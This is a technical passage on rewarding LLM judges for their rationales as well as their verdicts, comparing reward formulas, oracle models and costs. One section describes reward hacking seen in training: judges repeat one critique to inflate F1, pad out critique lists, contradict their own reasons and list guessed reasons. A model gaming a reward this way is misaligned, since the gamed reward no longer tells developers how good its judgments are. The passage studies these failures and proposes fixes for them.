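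They also tested giving the process reward even when the verdict was wrong. Average accuracy across seven tests fell by about 0.6 points, from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the variant scored higher than the full method on two of the tests. This is weak evidence for the substantial fall they report. The paper states the full method's average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The training curves are more persuasive, because when the reward wasn't restricted to correct verdicts, the judge's critiques stopped becoming more similar to the human ones, or became less similar, late in training. This fits the earlier finding that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques, since rewarding such a critique would often be a mistake by the checker.

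### No reward without a good rationale

R-Align's formula is stricter. If $v$ is 1 when the checker accepts the rationale and 0 when it does not, then

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and } v = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct verdict with a rejected rationale receives the same reward as a wrong verdict. Lai and colleagues used this all-or-nothing reward with PPO rather than GRPO. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, compare the judge's rationales with references written by Gemini 3 Pro.

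The Qwen team's formula also gives nothing for a wrong verdict, but it grades the rationales behind correct ones:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \text{AP}$$

AP stands for average precision, a measure from research on search engines, where a useful result is worth more near the top of the page. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and Qwen3-Turbo matches them with the human reasons. Let $h$ be the number of human reasons and $n$ the number the judge lists. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 if not, and let $P@k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that have one. Then

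$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P@k \times m_k$$

The advertisement case had four human reasons. Suppose a judge lists five reasons and three of them match. If the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the precision at those positions is 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is 2.75 ÷ 4 = 0.69. If the same three reasons are in positions 3, 4 and 5, below two remarks about emoji and layout, the precision is 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and AP drops to 0.36. Recall stays at 75% and F1 is also unchanged, because neither depends on the order of the reasons.

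Wang, Liu and colleagues chose average precision so that the judge would rank the reasons people care about above the others. Average precision only partly achieves this, because the human reasons are not ranked. A judge scores higher if it moves a matched reason above an unmatched one, but not if it reorders two matched reasons, such as by moving the missing product name above the hashtags. As printed, the formula also gives full credit for any matched reason, even if the match was worth only 0.25 on MetaJudge's scale.

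### The same four outputs under each formula

Suppose a judge writes four outputs about one pair of answers. One has a correct verdict and a sound rationale, two have correct verdicts and unsound rationales, and the fourth has a wrong verdict and an unsound rationale. All four use the right format. Under an outcome reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. R1-Reward's formula gives 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, RM-NLHF's with $\lambda = 1$ gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, and R-Align's gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO converts these rewards into the following advantages:

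| Formula | Correct, sound | Correct, unsound (each of two) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| OS-Oracle | +0.66 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| R1-Reward | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| RM-NLHF, $\lambda = 1$ | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| R-Align | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

This comparison applies every formula to the same check and the same group normalisation, although the original studies differed in both. OS-Oracle and R1-Reward check whether the verdict follows from the rationale, while RM-NLHF and R-Align check whether the rationale agrees with a reference. R1-Reward normalises over a batch rather than a group, and R-Align uses PPO. The table therefore compares the formulas and doesn't predict how the published judges would behave.

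Under R1-Reward's formula, training still makes the two unsound rationales more likely, but less so than an outcome reward would. RM-NLHF's formula does not change their likelihood, and R-Align's makes them less likely. R-Align's formula also penalises the wrong verdict only a third as much as an outcome reward does, and no more than it penalises a correct verdict with a poor rationale.

The Qwen team's formula gives the same advantages as R-Align's if AP is 1 for the sound rationale and 0 for the others, but partial credit changes them. Suppose there are four human reasons, the sound rationale matches two of them in its first two places, and each unsound rationale matches one in third place. The rewards are 0.5 for the sound rationale, 0.083 for each unsound one and 0 for the wrong verdict, and the advantages are +1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85. Training still discourages the unsound rationales,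 but it discourages the wrong verdict about twice as much. Because the rewards are normalised, it makes no difference that the best one is only 0.5.

For formulas that add a bonus $b$ to a correct verdict, a simple rule determines what happens to an unsound rationale. Let $w$ be the share of outputs in the group with wrong verdicts and $s$ the share with correct verdicts and sound rationales. The mean reward is $1 - w + bs$, ignoring the format term, which is the same for every output. A correct verdict with an unsound rationale has a reward of 1, so its advantage is positive when

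$$w > bs$$

In the example, $w$ and $s$ are both 1/4, so the advantage becomes zero when $b$ reaches 1. On easier pairs, where few verdicts are wrong, even a small bonus makes training discourage unsound rationales. If all eight outputs in a group have correct verdicts and half have sound rationales, the sound ones get an advantage of +1 and the unsound ones −1 for any positive $b$. With an outcome reward alone, all eight would get the same reward, so the judge would learn nothing from that group.

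On hard pairs, a bonus may not help. If seven of eight verdicts are wrong and the eighth is a lucky guess, no output earns the bonus, and the guess still gets an advantage of +2.65, as it would under an outcome reward. Bonus formulas are therefore least effective at discouraging guessing on the pairs where the judge guesses most often.

### The cost of a strict gate on hard pairs

R-Align's formula gives a reward of zero to the lucky guess and to the other seven outputs. Because all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. PPO has a similar problem because its extra network learns to expect a reward of about zero on such pairs, so another zero teaches the judge little.

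This may not be common. Going by its fidelity score, Qwen3-14B would have passed the gate on 44.5% of HelpSteer3 pairs before training. Lai and colleagues report lower scores for Qwen3-8B, 39.5% on HelpSteer3 and 34.1% on PPE-Preference. If a judge had a 44.5% chance of success on every pair, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain no success.

But some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose that on a hard pair the judge reasons soundly 5% of the time. When it does, its verdict is always right, and otherwise it guesses at random. A gate would then give no signal in about two-thirds of groups of eight, because they would contain no sound rationale. With a reliable oracle, it would reinforce sound reasoning in the rest. An outcome reward would give a signal in nearly every group, because about half the verdicts would be correct. But only about a tenth of those correct verdicts would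 rest on sound reasoning, so the outcome reward would mostly reinforce guesses.

The case for a strict gate is weaker when the oracle is less reliable. In the four-output example, suppose the two "unsound" rationales give good reasons that the reference omits. R-Align's formula would penalise them as if the verdicts were wrong, while R1-Reward's would still encourage them a little. A strict gate therefore makes most sense where a good judge would have to name one particular fault, such as an arithmetic error or a forbidden ingredient. A bonus seems safer for creative writing, where a reference is likely to leave out some good reasons.

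Average precision gives partial credit, so a correct verdict whose rationale matches only one of four human reasons still earns some reward. Fewer groups then have identical rewards, but the comparison within a group may depend on small differences. For example, if every verdict in a group is correct and the best rationale differs from the others only because its one match is listed second instead of third, normalisation turns this difference into a large advantage.

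### How judges exploit a reward for reasons

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. If the reward ignores the verdict, two outputs with the same reasons receive the same advantage even when their verdicts differ, so training doesn't favor the verdict that the reasons support. Outcome rewards also led to contradictions in OS-Oracle and R1-Reward, because they ignore the rationale.

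When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge for recall, the share of human arguments it had found, the judge learned to write an excessive number of critiques. This raised the training reward but lowered the judge's benchmark scores.

F1 also penalises irrelevant critiques, but in long training runs the judge got around that too, by repeating the same critique over and over. Its outputs became very long and the process reward rose implausibly, while the outcome reward fell. To see how repetition could raise F1, suppose the humans made two core arguments, and the judge makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. If the judge states its one good argument four times and the checker counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, which is enough for the full process reward even though the judge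 has added no new argument.

Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by telling the checker to look for repeated arguments before measuring similarity. MetaJudge's one-match limit blocks this trick more directly, because once one copy of a reason has been matched, the extra copies have nothing left to match.

The outcome reward fell even though RM-NLHF gives the process reward only for correct verdicts. Under this rule, a less accurate judge can still have a higher average reward if it receives the process reward more often. With $\lambda = 1$, a judge that is right 80% of the time and receives the process reward on 30% of its correct verdicts has an average reward of 1.04. A judge that is right 70% of the time and receives it on every correct verdict averages 1.40.

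Average precision doesn't penalize irrelevant reasons listed after the last match, because it adds up precision only at the positions where a reason matches. A judge that has run out of good reasons can therefore keep guessing, with a small gain if one guess matches and usually no loss if none does. Wang, Liu and colleagues limit the number of reasons during evaluation but not during training. Later matches do add less to the score. If a judge's first three reasons match three of four human reasons and its fourteenth matches the remaining one, that last match adds only 0.07. A developer could remove the incentive to guess by keeping the limit during training or by lowering the score for each unmatched reason.

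### When the oracle gives every rationale the same score

All of these formulas depend on the oracle giving different scores to different rationales for the same pair. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is useful for working out what happens when the scores are the same, although its method, TraceLift, trains a planner and not a judge. The planner writes out reasoning for a mathematics or programming problem. A second model, the executor, uses that reasoning to produce the answer or program, and doesn't change during training. A trained reward model scores the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1 without seeing the result.

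TraceLift multiplies this quality score by the "uplift", which measures how much the reasoning helps the executor. If the executor succeeds 40% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the uplift is 0.4. For reasoning with a quality score $q$ and an uplift $u$, the reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where $R_{\text{exec}}$ is the score that the executor's answer receives for correctness. With an uplift of 0.4, reasoning of quality 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.18, and reasoning of quality 0.5 earns 0.10. The uplift can also be negative. Reasoning that lowers the executor's success rate from 40% to 20% loses 0.09 if its quality score is 0.9 and 0.05 if the score is 0.5. Polished reasoning that misleads the executor therefore costs the planner more than poor reasoning that does the same damage.

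Now suppose that the quality score is always the same number $c$. Write the uplift as $p - p_0$, where $p$ is the executor's success rate with the reasoning and $p_0$ its success rate without it:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\,c\,p - 0.5\,c\,p_0$$

All outputs in a GRPO group concern the same problem, so the last term is the same for each and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The rest of the reward depends only on how well the executor did. The constant $c$ affects how much the success rate counts relative to the single graded answer, but the quality score no longer ranks one piece of reasoning above another. An improvement over training without this bonus could therefore come entirely from measuring the success rate over several attempts.

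An oracle that gives every rationale from a judge the same score $c$ adds nothing to an outcome reward. A bonus formula then gives each correct verdict $1 + bc$ and each wrong one 0, and normalisation turns these into exactly the advantages of an outcome reward. In a weighted sum, subtracting the mean removes the constant. With a gate, the reward is the same as an outcome reward if every rationale passes, and there is no training signal if none do.

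When the oracle answers yes or no, a nearly constant score is almost as uninformative as a constant one. Suppose an oracle accepts 98% of rationales, independently of one another. In about 85% of groups of eight, it accepts all of them, so its score doesn't help rank the outputs. Nearly constant scores on a continuous scale can be worse than uninformative, because GRPO can train the judge on noise in the oracle's scoring. Suppose four outputs all have correct verdicts and their rationales score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise, the last output gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, just as if the oracle had accepted one rationale and rejected three.

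An oracle's average agreement with human graders won't reveal this problem, because its scores can separate good rationales from bad ones across a dataset and still be much the same for every rationale about one pair. Before training, a developer can have the judge write several rationales for each of a few hundred pairs, have the oracle score each rationale twice, and check whether scores differ more between rationales for the same pair than between repeated scorings of the same rationale.

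## Which model serves as the oracle and how strong it must be

An oracle is useful only if its scores separate good rationales from bad ones for the same pair. Few teams buy these scores from the strongest available model throughout training. Most use a strong model once to prepare reference material, then use a cheaper checker for the repeated scoring. How strong the checker must be depends largely on how good the reference material is.

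### Who does what in each design

RM-NLHF comes closest to the simple design. In the first experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, every training pair came from HelpSteer3 and had human critiques. GPT-5-mini, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, scored every rationale. In their main run, only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs (22%) had human critiques. GPT-5-mini scored the rationales for those pairs, and a meta reward model no larger than the judge scored the rationales for the other 78%.

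The Qwen team's checker, Qwen3-Turbo, isn't stronger than the judge either. It is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger of the two models that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained as judges. R1-Reward's checker was also the same size as its judge, but its task was easier because it checked whether the verdict followed from the reasoning.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-GRM, a method that uses a strong model only before reinforcement learning, when a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters writes sample evaluations. During reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model checks parts of the judge's reasoning, and the judge also acts as its own teacher.

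| Method | Before reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | Annotators write critiques for 22% of pairs | GPT-5-mini checks those pairs and a meta reward model checks the rest |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference for every pair | GPT-OSS-120B checks every rationale |
| Qwen team's method | Annotators explain their choices and GPT-5 splits the explanations into single reasons | Qwen3-Turbo matches the judge's reasons with the human ones |
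| STEP-GRM | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B writes evaluations of the pairs | A trained 4B model checks single criteria and the judge teaches itself |

### A good reference can replace some of the checker's strength

The 49-critique test from RM-NLHF is the most direct comparison of a stronger checker with a better reference. The table shows how many critiques each model classified correctly, along with the prices Wang, Wang and colleagues list. The last two columns use the F1 overlap with the human critique, first on all arguments and then on only the core ones.

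| Checker | Price per million tokens | No reference | All arguments | Core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $15.00 | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.00 | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.60 | 13 | 37 | 36 |

With a reference, GPT-4o-mini did as well on core arguments as Gemini did without one, at a twenty-fifth of the price. The reference helped GPT-4o-mini get 23 more critiques right and Gemini 9 more. Model strength still mattered, since Gemini did best in every column. Leaving out the nitpicks also helped the two stronger models and not the weakest, perhaps because deciding which arguments are central takes some judgment. But leaving them out changed the results by only three or four critiques, which could easily be chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini, which got three fewer right than Gemini for less than a seventh of the price.

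R-Align's results are similar. When Lai and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on HelpSteer3, 37.9% of its correct verdicts had a misaligned rationale. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better, at 34.9%. Yet GPT-OSS-120B was the best of four open models at recognising whether another model's rationale contained the reasons in a reference. Finding the decisive reason evidently takes a different skill from recognising it in another model's rationale, so a model's rank as a judge is a poor guide to how well it will check rationales.

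Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that matching reasons is easy enough for an ordinary model. They scored the same set of judges with Qwen3-Plus, which doesn't reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek-R1, which does. The scores were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence for using a modest checker to compare judges, but weaker evidence for using one in training, because each score was an average over many pairs and GRPO depends on the scores of individual rationales. Qwen3-Turbo, the checker used in training, was also smaller than both of those models.

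If a modest checker is enough, the hard part is mostly writing the reference, and the two teams disagree about whether a language model can do it. Wang, Liu and colleagues think language models can't yet replace human annotators, because even the best ones recover only about 40% of the human reasons. Lai and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write every reference. Its task is easier than the one behind the 40% figure, because it is given the winning answer and, for HelpSteer3, the annotators' comments. For the other training data, it still has to infer the annotators' reasons, and the 40% figure is a reason to distrust those inferences. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by either the cost of human annotation or the reasoning ability of proprietary models.

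### R-Align's choice of checker

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check rationales in their benchmark, but considered it "prohibitively expensive" for the many queries that reinforcement learning needs. To find a substitute, they measured how well four openly available models agreed with Gemini's decisions to accept or reject a rationale. The scores are F1 values, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
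|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 83.53 | 78.35 | 81.22 | 76.43 |
| PPE-Preference | 84.33 | 77.93 | 80.76 | 77.18 |
| RewardBench2 | 90.68 | 86.47 | 89.49 | 89.35 |

The oracle is GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest agreement on all three datasets. Its lead over Qwen3-14B was modest, between 1.2 and 3.6 points. Larger models weren't always better, as Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B on every dataset.

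These F1 scores may overstate how good the checkers are, because a checker that accepts nearly everything can score high when most rationales deserve to pass. Gemini accepted 79.9% of Qwen3-14B's rationales for correct verdicts on RewardBench2, 60.0% on HelpSteer3 and 63.1% on PPE-Preference. If the rationales in this test also came from Qwen3-14B and F1 treats acceptance as the positive result, a program that accepted every rationale would score 88.8, 75.0 and 77.4. Qwen3-8B's scores are within two points of these. GPT-OSS-120B clearly beats the program on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference, but by less than two points on RewardBench2.

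A checker that accepts everything adds nothing to an outcome reward, so a more useful figure would be the share of Gemini's rejections that each substitute also rejects. A developer could calculate this from the same decisions.

The table also measures agreement with Gemini, not with people. Human annotators largely agreed with Gemini on a small sample, but GPT-OSS-120B can add its own mistakes to Gemini's. The comparison did not involve training a judge under each checker, so it doesn't show how much a few points of agreement would affect the trained judge.

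### What it costs to check every rationale

The cost of an oracle that scores every rationale is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{pairs} \times \text{rationales per pair} \times \text{tokens per check} \times \text{price per token}$$

where a pair counts again each time training returns to it. RM-NLHF's main run took 1,200 steps with 256 pairs per step and eight outputs per pair, or about 2.46 million rationales. Suppose that each check uses 2,000 tokens, including the instructions, the critiques and the reply. The table applies the two higher prices from the 49-critique test to three ways of using a proprietary model. The second row includes the 290,000 checks needed to prepare the meta reward model.

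| Use of the proprietary model | Calls | At $2 per million tokens | At $15 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every rationale | 2.46 million | $9,800 | $74,000 |
| Check only pairs with human critiques | 0.83 million | $3,300 | $25,000 |
| Write one reference per pair | 0.16 million | $660 | $4,900 |

For comparison, training the 7-billion-parameter judge took 32 Nvidia A100 processors about 65 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the hardware would cost about $4,200. Having Gemini check every rationale would cost nearly 18 times as much, so Lai and colleagues' objection is understandable. GPT-5-mini's actual share of the work would cost less than the hardware. R-Align can afford to have Gemini write the references because it writes each one only once, and the cheaper checker can reuse it for every rationale about that pair.

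These rough estimates use the paper's prices, which a developer would need to replace with current ones. They also apply a single price to all tokens, though providers usually charge less for input tokens, which make up most of a check. But a reasoning model may write thousands of billable tokens before it replies. At 10,000 tokens per check, every figure in the table would be five times higher.

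Calls to the oracle can also delay training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) counts the calls in a similar setup, where GPT-4o-mini graded a policy's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. With 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, each prompt needed 80 calls, which came to about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues point out that slow replies, rate limits and failed calls can hold up training, because the policy can't update until the scores arrive.

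Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced this delay by having GPT-5-mini score finished rationales while the judge was still writing others. For the 7B judge, a training step took 156 seconds with an outcome reward, 289 seconds when scoring waited for all the rationales, and 196 seconds when scoring overlapped with writing. For the 32B judge, overlapping removed almost all the delay from GPT-5-mini, but a step still took 766 seconds instead of 655, mainly because of the meta reward model.

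### How RM-NLHF's meta reward model keeps up with the judge

The meta reward model, which stands in for GPT-5-mini on pairs without human critiques, starts from the same model as the judge, but its final layer outputs a single number. Its inputs are the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. Training has two stages, beginning with preparation before reinforcement learning:

1. The judge writes eight evaluations of each HelpSteer3 pair.
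2. GPT-5-mini compares their critiques with the human ones, and RM-NLHF's formula turns the results into rewards.
3. The meta reward model learns to predict these rewards without seeing the human critique. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward.

Each step of reinforcement learning then repeats the following cycle:

1. The judge writes eight evaluations of each pair in the batch.
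2. GPT-5-mini helps to score the evaluations of pairs that have human critiques.
3. The meta reward model trains on these new scores.
4. The updated meta reward model scores the evaluations of the remaining pairs.
5. The judge trains on both sets of rewards.

The meta reward model needs these updates because it is initially trained only on critiques from the untrained judge, whose writing changes during training. After training, RM-NLHF's judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than a judge trained on an outcome reward, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A meta reward model that associated "incorrect" with good critiques might keep rewarding the word after the judge had begun to use it everywhere, even where nothing was wrong. New scores from GPT-5-mini can help correct such shortcuts.

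Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked how well the meta reward model agreed with scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced from human critiques. Agreement stayed high throughout training with updates, but gradually fell from a similar starting level without them.

They also compared the judges that resulted. For this experiment, they treated half of HelpSteer3 as if it had no human critiques and varied the reward on that half. The scores are average accuracies across seven tests, for judges trained from two different models:

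| Reward on pairs without critiques | Qwen-7B judge | Llama-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Meta reward model, never updated | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Meta reward model, updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated meta reward model, ignoring the label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having a meta reward model at all, and updating it added another 0.6 to 0.8 points. Updating too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch, reduced the Qwen judge's average to 54.1%. Checking the verdict against the label limits the harm a bad estimate can do. Ignoring the label slightly helped the Qwen judge, but the Llama judge's accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

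In the main run, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the meta reward model on HelpSteer3, then used it to score rationales about mathematics, safety and social-media pairs from other collections. They also tried training it on those pairs, using their labels as a rough guide to critique quality. They report that this did worse and conclude that the HelpSteer3 critiques transfer well. But individual test scores average 63.3% with the extra data and 63.4% without it, which is practically equal. A direct test would be to collect human critiques for a few hundred safety or mathematics pairs and check the model's estimates against them.

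### STEP-GRM's self-teacher

In STEP-GRM, the judge writes its own rubric for each pair of answers. It states which answer each criterion favours, or calls a tie, and then gives its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues supervise the choice of criteria separately from the individual comparisons.

For the choice of criteria, the judge first writes its evaluation without help. The same model then goes over that text with a reference rubric added to its prompt and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. It doesn't write a new evaluation. If $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, the difference between the two log-probabilities is

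$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid \text{with reference}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid \text{without reference})$$

and the token receives the weight

$$g_t = \sigma(5\,\Delta_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training makes each token more likely in proportion to its weight. Suppose the judge gave a token a probability of 20%. If the reference raises this to 30%, the weight is 0.88. If the reference lowers it to 10%, the weight is 0.03, so training barely reinforces the token. The judge gradually learns to choose the criteria it would have chosen with the reference in front of it. This training signal is separate from the reward, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues add it to the GRPO objective with a weight of 0.1.

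The self-teacher has the same parameters as the judge, so its only advantage is seeing the reference. Rezaei and colleagues used a similar self-teacher for policies and found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met 33% of the rubric on medical questions when it saw only the question, and 78% when it also saw the rubric. Across four models, the trained policies kept only about 20% of the self-teacher's advantage on medical questions and 11% on science questions. Before training a judge, a developer could have it evaluate a sample of pairs with and without the reference. If the reference makes little difference, the judge has little to learn from a self-teacher.

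### A small trained checker and a large untrained one

STEP-GRM uses a 4-billion-parameter model, the "probe", to check whether the judge applies its criteria correctly, which the self-teacher doesn't do. The probe receives the prompt, both answers and one criterion, and decides which answer the criterion favours. It never sees the judge's verdict or other criteria. The judge's reward for this part is the share of its comparisons that agree with the probe's.

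In the packed-lunch example, suppose the judge lists three criteria: the lunch contains no peanuts, it needs no reheating, and the answer states how much food to pack. The judge marks all three as favouring the sandwich. The probe gives the same result for the first two but marks the third as a tie, because neither answer gives quantities. The judge earns two-thirds of the available reward. This discourages picking a winner first and then making every criterion support it.

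The overall reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Unlike R-Align's formula, this one gives a wrong verdict with perfect comparisons the same reward as a correct verdict with none right.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4B judge with several different probes and averaged its scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a test that pairs subtle errors with misleading style:

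| Probe | Judge's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, no special training | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 79.7 |

Training the probe helped more than making it eight times larger, although the results span only 1.2 points. But the trained probe's 10,000 training examples came from evaluations by the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, so some of that model's judgment reached the judge through the probe.

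A stronger checker does seem to help on other tasks. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader for a 7B policy, the policy's best score rose from 36.3% to 39.2% on science questions and from 35.5% to 36.7% on medical ones. Their graders had to decide whether a long technical answer met each criterion, which takes more knowledge than matching two lists of reasons. Most of their results come from single runs, but the 2.9-point science gain is well above the variation of about 0.4 points they found when they repeated a medical run.

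STEP-GRM also freezes its probe during reinforcement learning, whereas RM-NLHF updates its meta reward model at every step. Chen, Zhao and colleagues freeze the probe so that it and the judge don't drift together towards comparisons that only the two of them agree on. Each choice suits what the checker reads. The meta reward model reads the judge's critiques, whose style changes during training, and human critiques keep its updates tied to an outside standard. The probe reads only the answers and a criterion, so it doesn't have to interpret the judge's arguments, though new kinds of criteria could still cause errors.

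### Dependence on a provider

A team that calls a proprietary model during training depends on the model's provider to keep it available and unchanged. A model name ending in "latest" can refer to a different model from one month to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues used one such name, "gpt-4o-latest", for one of their comparison judges. A dated name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", normally refers to one version until the provider retires it.

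Changing the oracle halfway through a run could alter what the judge learns. If the new version accepts vague reasons that the old one rejected, training will begin to reinforce them, and the reward will rise even though the judge hasn't improved. In RM-NLHF, the meta reward model would also learn the new standard and apply it to the pairs without human critiques. A developer can watch for this by having the oracle rescore the same few hundred rationales at regular intervals.

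R-Align is less exposed to a model's retirement because the developer can store the references that Gemini 3 Pro writes, and anyone with a copy of GPT-OSS-120B can repeat the checking. If Gemini 3 Pro were retired, though, the developer could no longer add references in the same style. STEP-GRM needs no outside provider during reinforcement learning because the team runs the probe on its own hardware.

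Contracts may also limit the choice of oracle. Large providers have often barred customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models, and such a rule could cover a judge that helps to train a general-purpose assistant. STEP-GRM's judge first learns to imitate a stronger model's evaluations, R-Align rewards its judge for giving the same reasons as Gemini but never trains it on Gemini's text, and RM-NLHF takes only a score from GPT-5-mini. A provider may not distinguish between these uses, so a developer should check the current terms before collecting any references or scores. Openly available models have their own licences, but a developer who has downloaded one can keep using the same version.

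## What the judge inherits from the oracle

Any oracle will misjudge some rationales, and training treats those mistakes as correct. The harm depends partly on how many mistakes there are, but mostly on whether they follow a pattern the judge can learn.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose an oracle accepts 90% of valid rationales and 10% of invalid ones, and its errors don't depend on how the judge writes. Valid rationales then pass 80 percentage points more often than invalid ones, compared with 100 points under a perfect oracle. These random errors weaken the training signal, so the judge needs more examples to learn the same thing. They don't teach the judge a false preference, because no writing habit makes an invalid rationale more likely to pass.

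Now suppose that the oracle is more lenient towards long rationales, and accepts these shares:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90% | 98% |
| Invalid | 10% | 30% |

If half of the judge's rationales are valid, whatever their length, the oracle accepts 50% of the short ones and 64% of the long ones. The judge can therefore earn more reward by writing longer rationales, without making more of them valid. To gain the same 14 percentage points with short rationales, it would have to raise the valid share from 50% to 67.5%. With long rationales, the oracle would still accept half even if only 29% were valid. This error is systematic because it varies with length, which the judge can change.

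In this example, validity still raises the pass rate more than length does. Averaged over both lengths, valid rationales pass 94% of the time and invalid ones 20%. But adding three sentences is easier than finding the decisive fault in an answer. Length also matters most on hard pairs, where fewer rationales are valid. If only 5% are valid, writing at length raises the pass rate from 14% to 33%.

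The oracle's overall accuracy doesn't show its length bias. With equal numbers of all four kinds of rationale, this oracle is right 87% of the time. An oracle that accepts 87% of valid rationales and 13% of invalid ones, regardless of length, is equally accurate. Once the judge has learned to write only long rationales, the biased oracle's accuracy drops to 84%.

### How a strong model's preferences reach the judge

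Even in designs where the strong model scores nothing during reinforcement learning, its preferences can enter at other points:

- Preference labels. GPT-4o chose the winner in 80,000 of RRM's training pairs. Any taste for longer answers in those choices would have become part of the outcome reward.
- References. Gemini 3 Pro's references in R-Align determine which reasons count as good ones.
- Scores. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini's checks reach the judge both directly and through the meta reward model of Wang, Wang and colleagues. That model in effect predicts the average reward for each kind of rationale, so it smooths out random mistakes but reproduces systematic ones. With the oracle in the table, it would learn to give an invalid rationale three times as much credit for being long.
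- Choice of examples. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which a strong model agrees with the label, the judge never trains on cases where people and the model differ.

### References written to fit a label

R-Align's references can end up justifying wrong labels. Most of the training pairs Lai and colleagues used came with a label but no human explanation. For these, Gemini 3 Pro has to justify the label, and it has no way to report that the label looks wrong.

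Suppose an annotator had clicked the wrong button on the packed-lunch pair, so that the label favoured the peanut noodles for the allergic child. Gemini might then write that noodles make a more filling meal. The judge would receive the reward only if it chose the noodles and also said they were more filling, and would receive nothing for choosing the sandwich to avoid the peanuts.

On a mislabelled pair, R-Align's formula rewards fewer outputs than an outcome reward, which would have rewarded every output that chose the noodles. But each output it does reward contains a bad reason that the judge could apply elsewhere. If labelling mistakes are scattered, the invented reasons will vary and probably do little damage. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer without reading closely, Gemini would repeatedly cite thoroughness as a strength, and the judge would learn to reward thoroughness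 for its own sake.

The checker's instructions attribute even these references to a "human expert", so they give the checker little basis for rejecting a weak justification. A developer could test whether the wording matters by changing "human expert" to "language model" and rerunning the checker on the same rationales.

Gemini may also favour its own reasons. Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge and also used it to write the references and check the rationales. Its rate of spurious correctness was 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. The next-best model, GPT-5 in thinking mode, had at least twice that rate on each, although Gemini didn't have the highest label accuracy on any of the three. Gemini may reason better than the other models, but its low rates could also come from agreeing with itself. No other study discussed here comes closer to direct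 evidence that an oracle favours its own reasons when it scores rationales.

One remedy is to let the reference writer abstain. Gemini could first judge each pair without seeing the label, and the developer could set aside the pairs where Gemini disagreed with the label, which would be 37% of PPE-Preference. Discarding all of these pairs would remove many labelling mistakes, but also cases where people had good reasons that Gemini missed, so the judge would inherit Gemini's preferences through the choice of examples. The developer could instead keep these pairs and train on them with a plain outcome reward, but RM-NLHF did worse when it mixed two kinds of reward in this way. Paying people to explain the disputed pairs seems the best use of a limited annotation budget.

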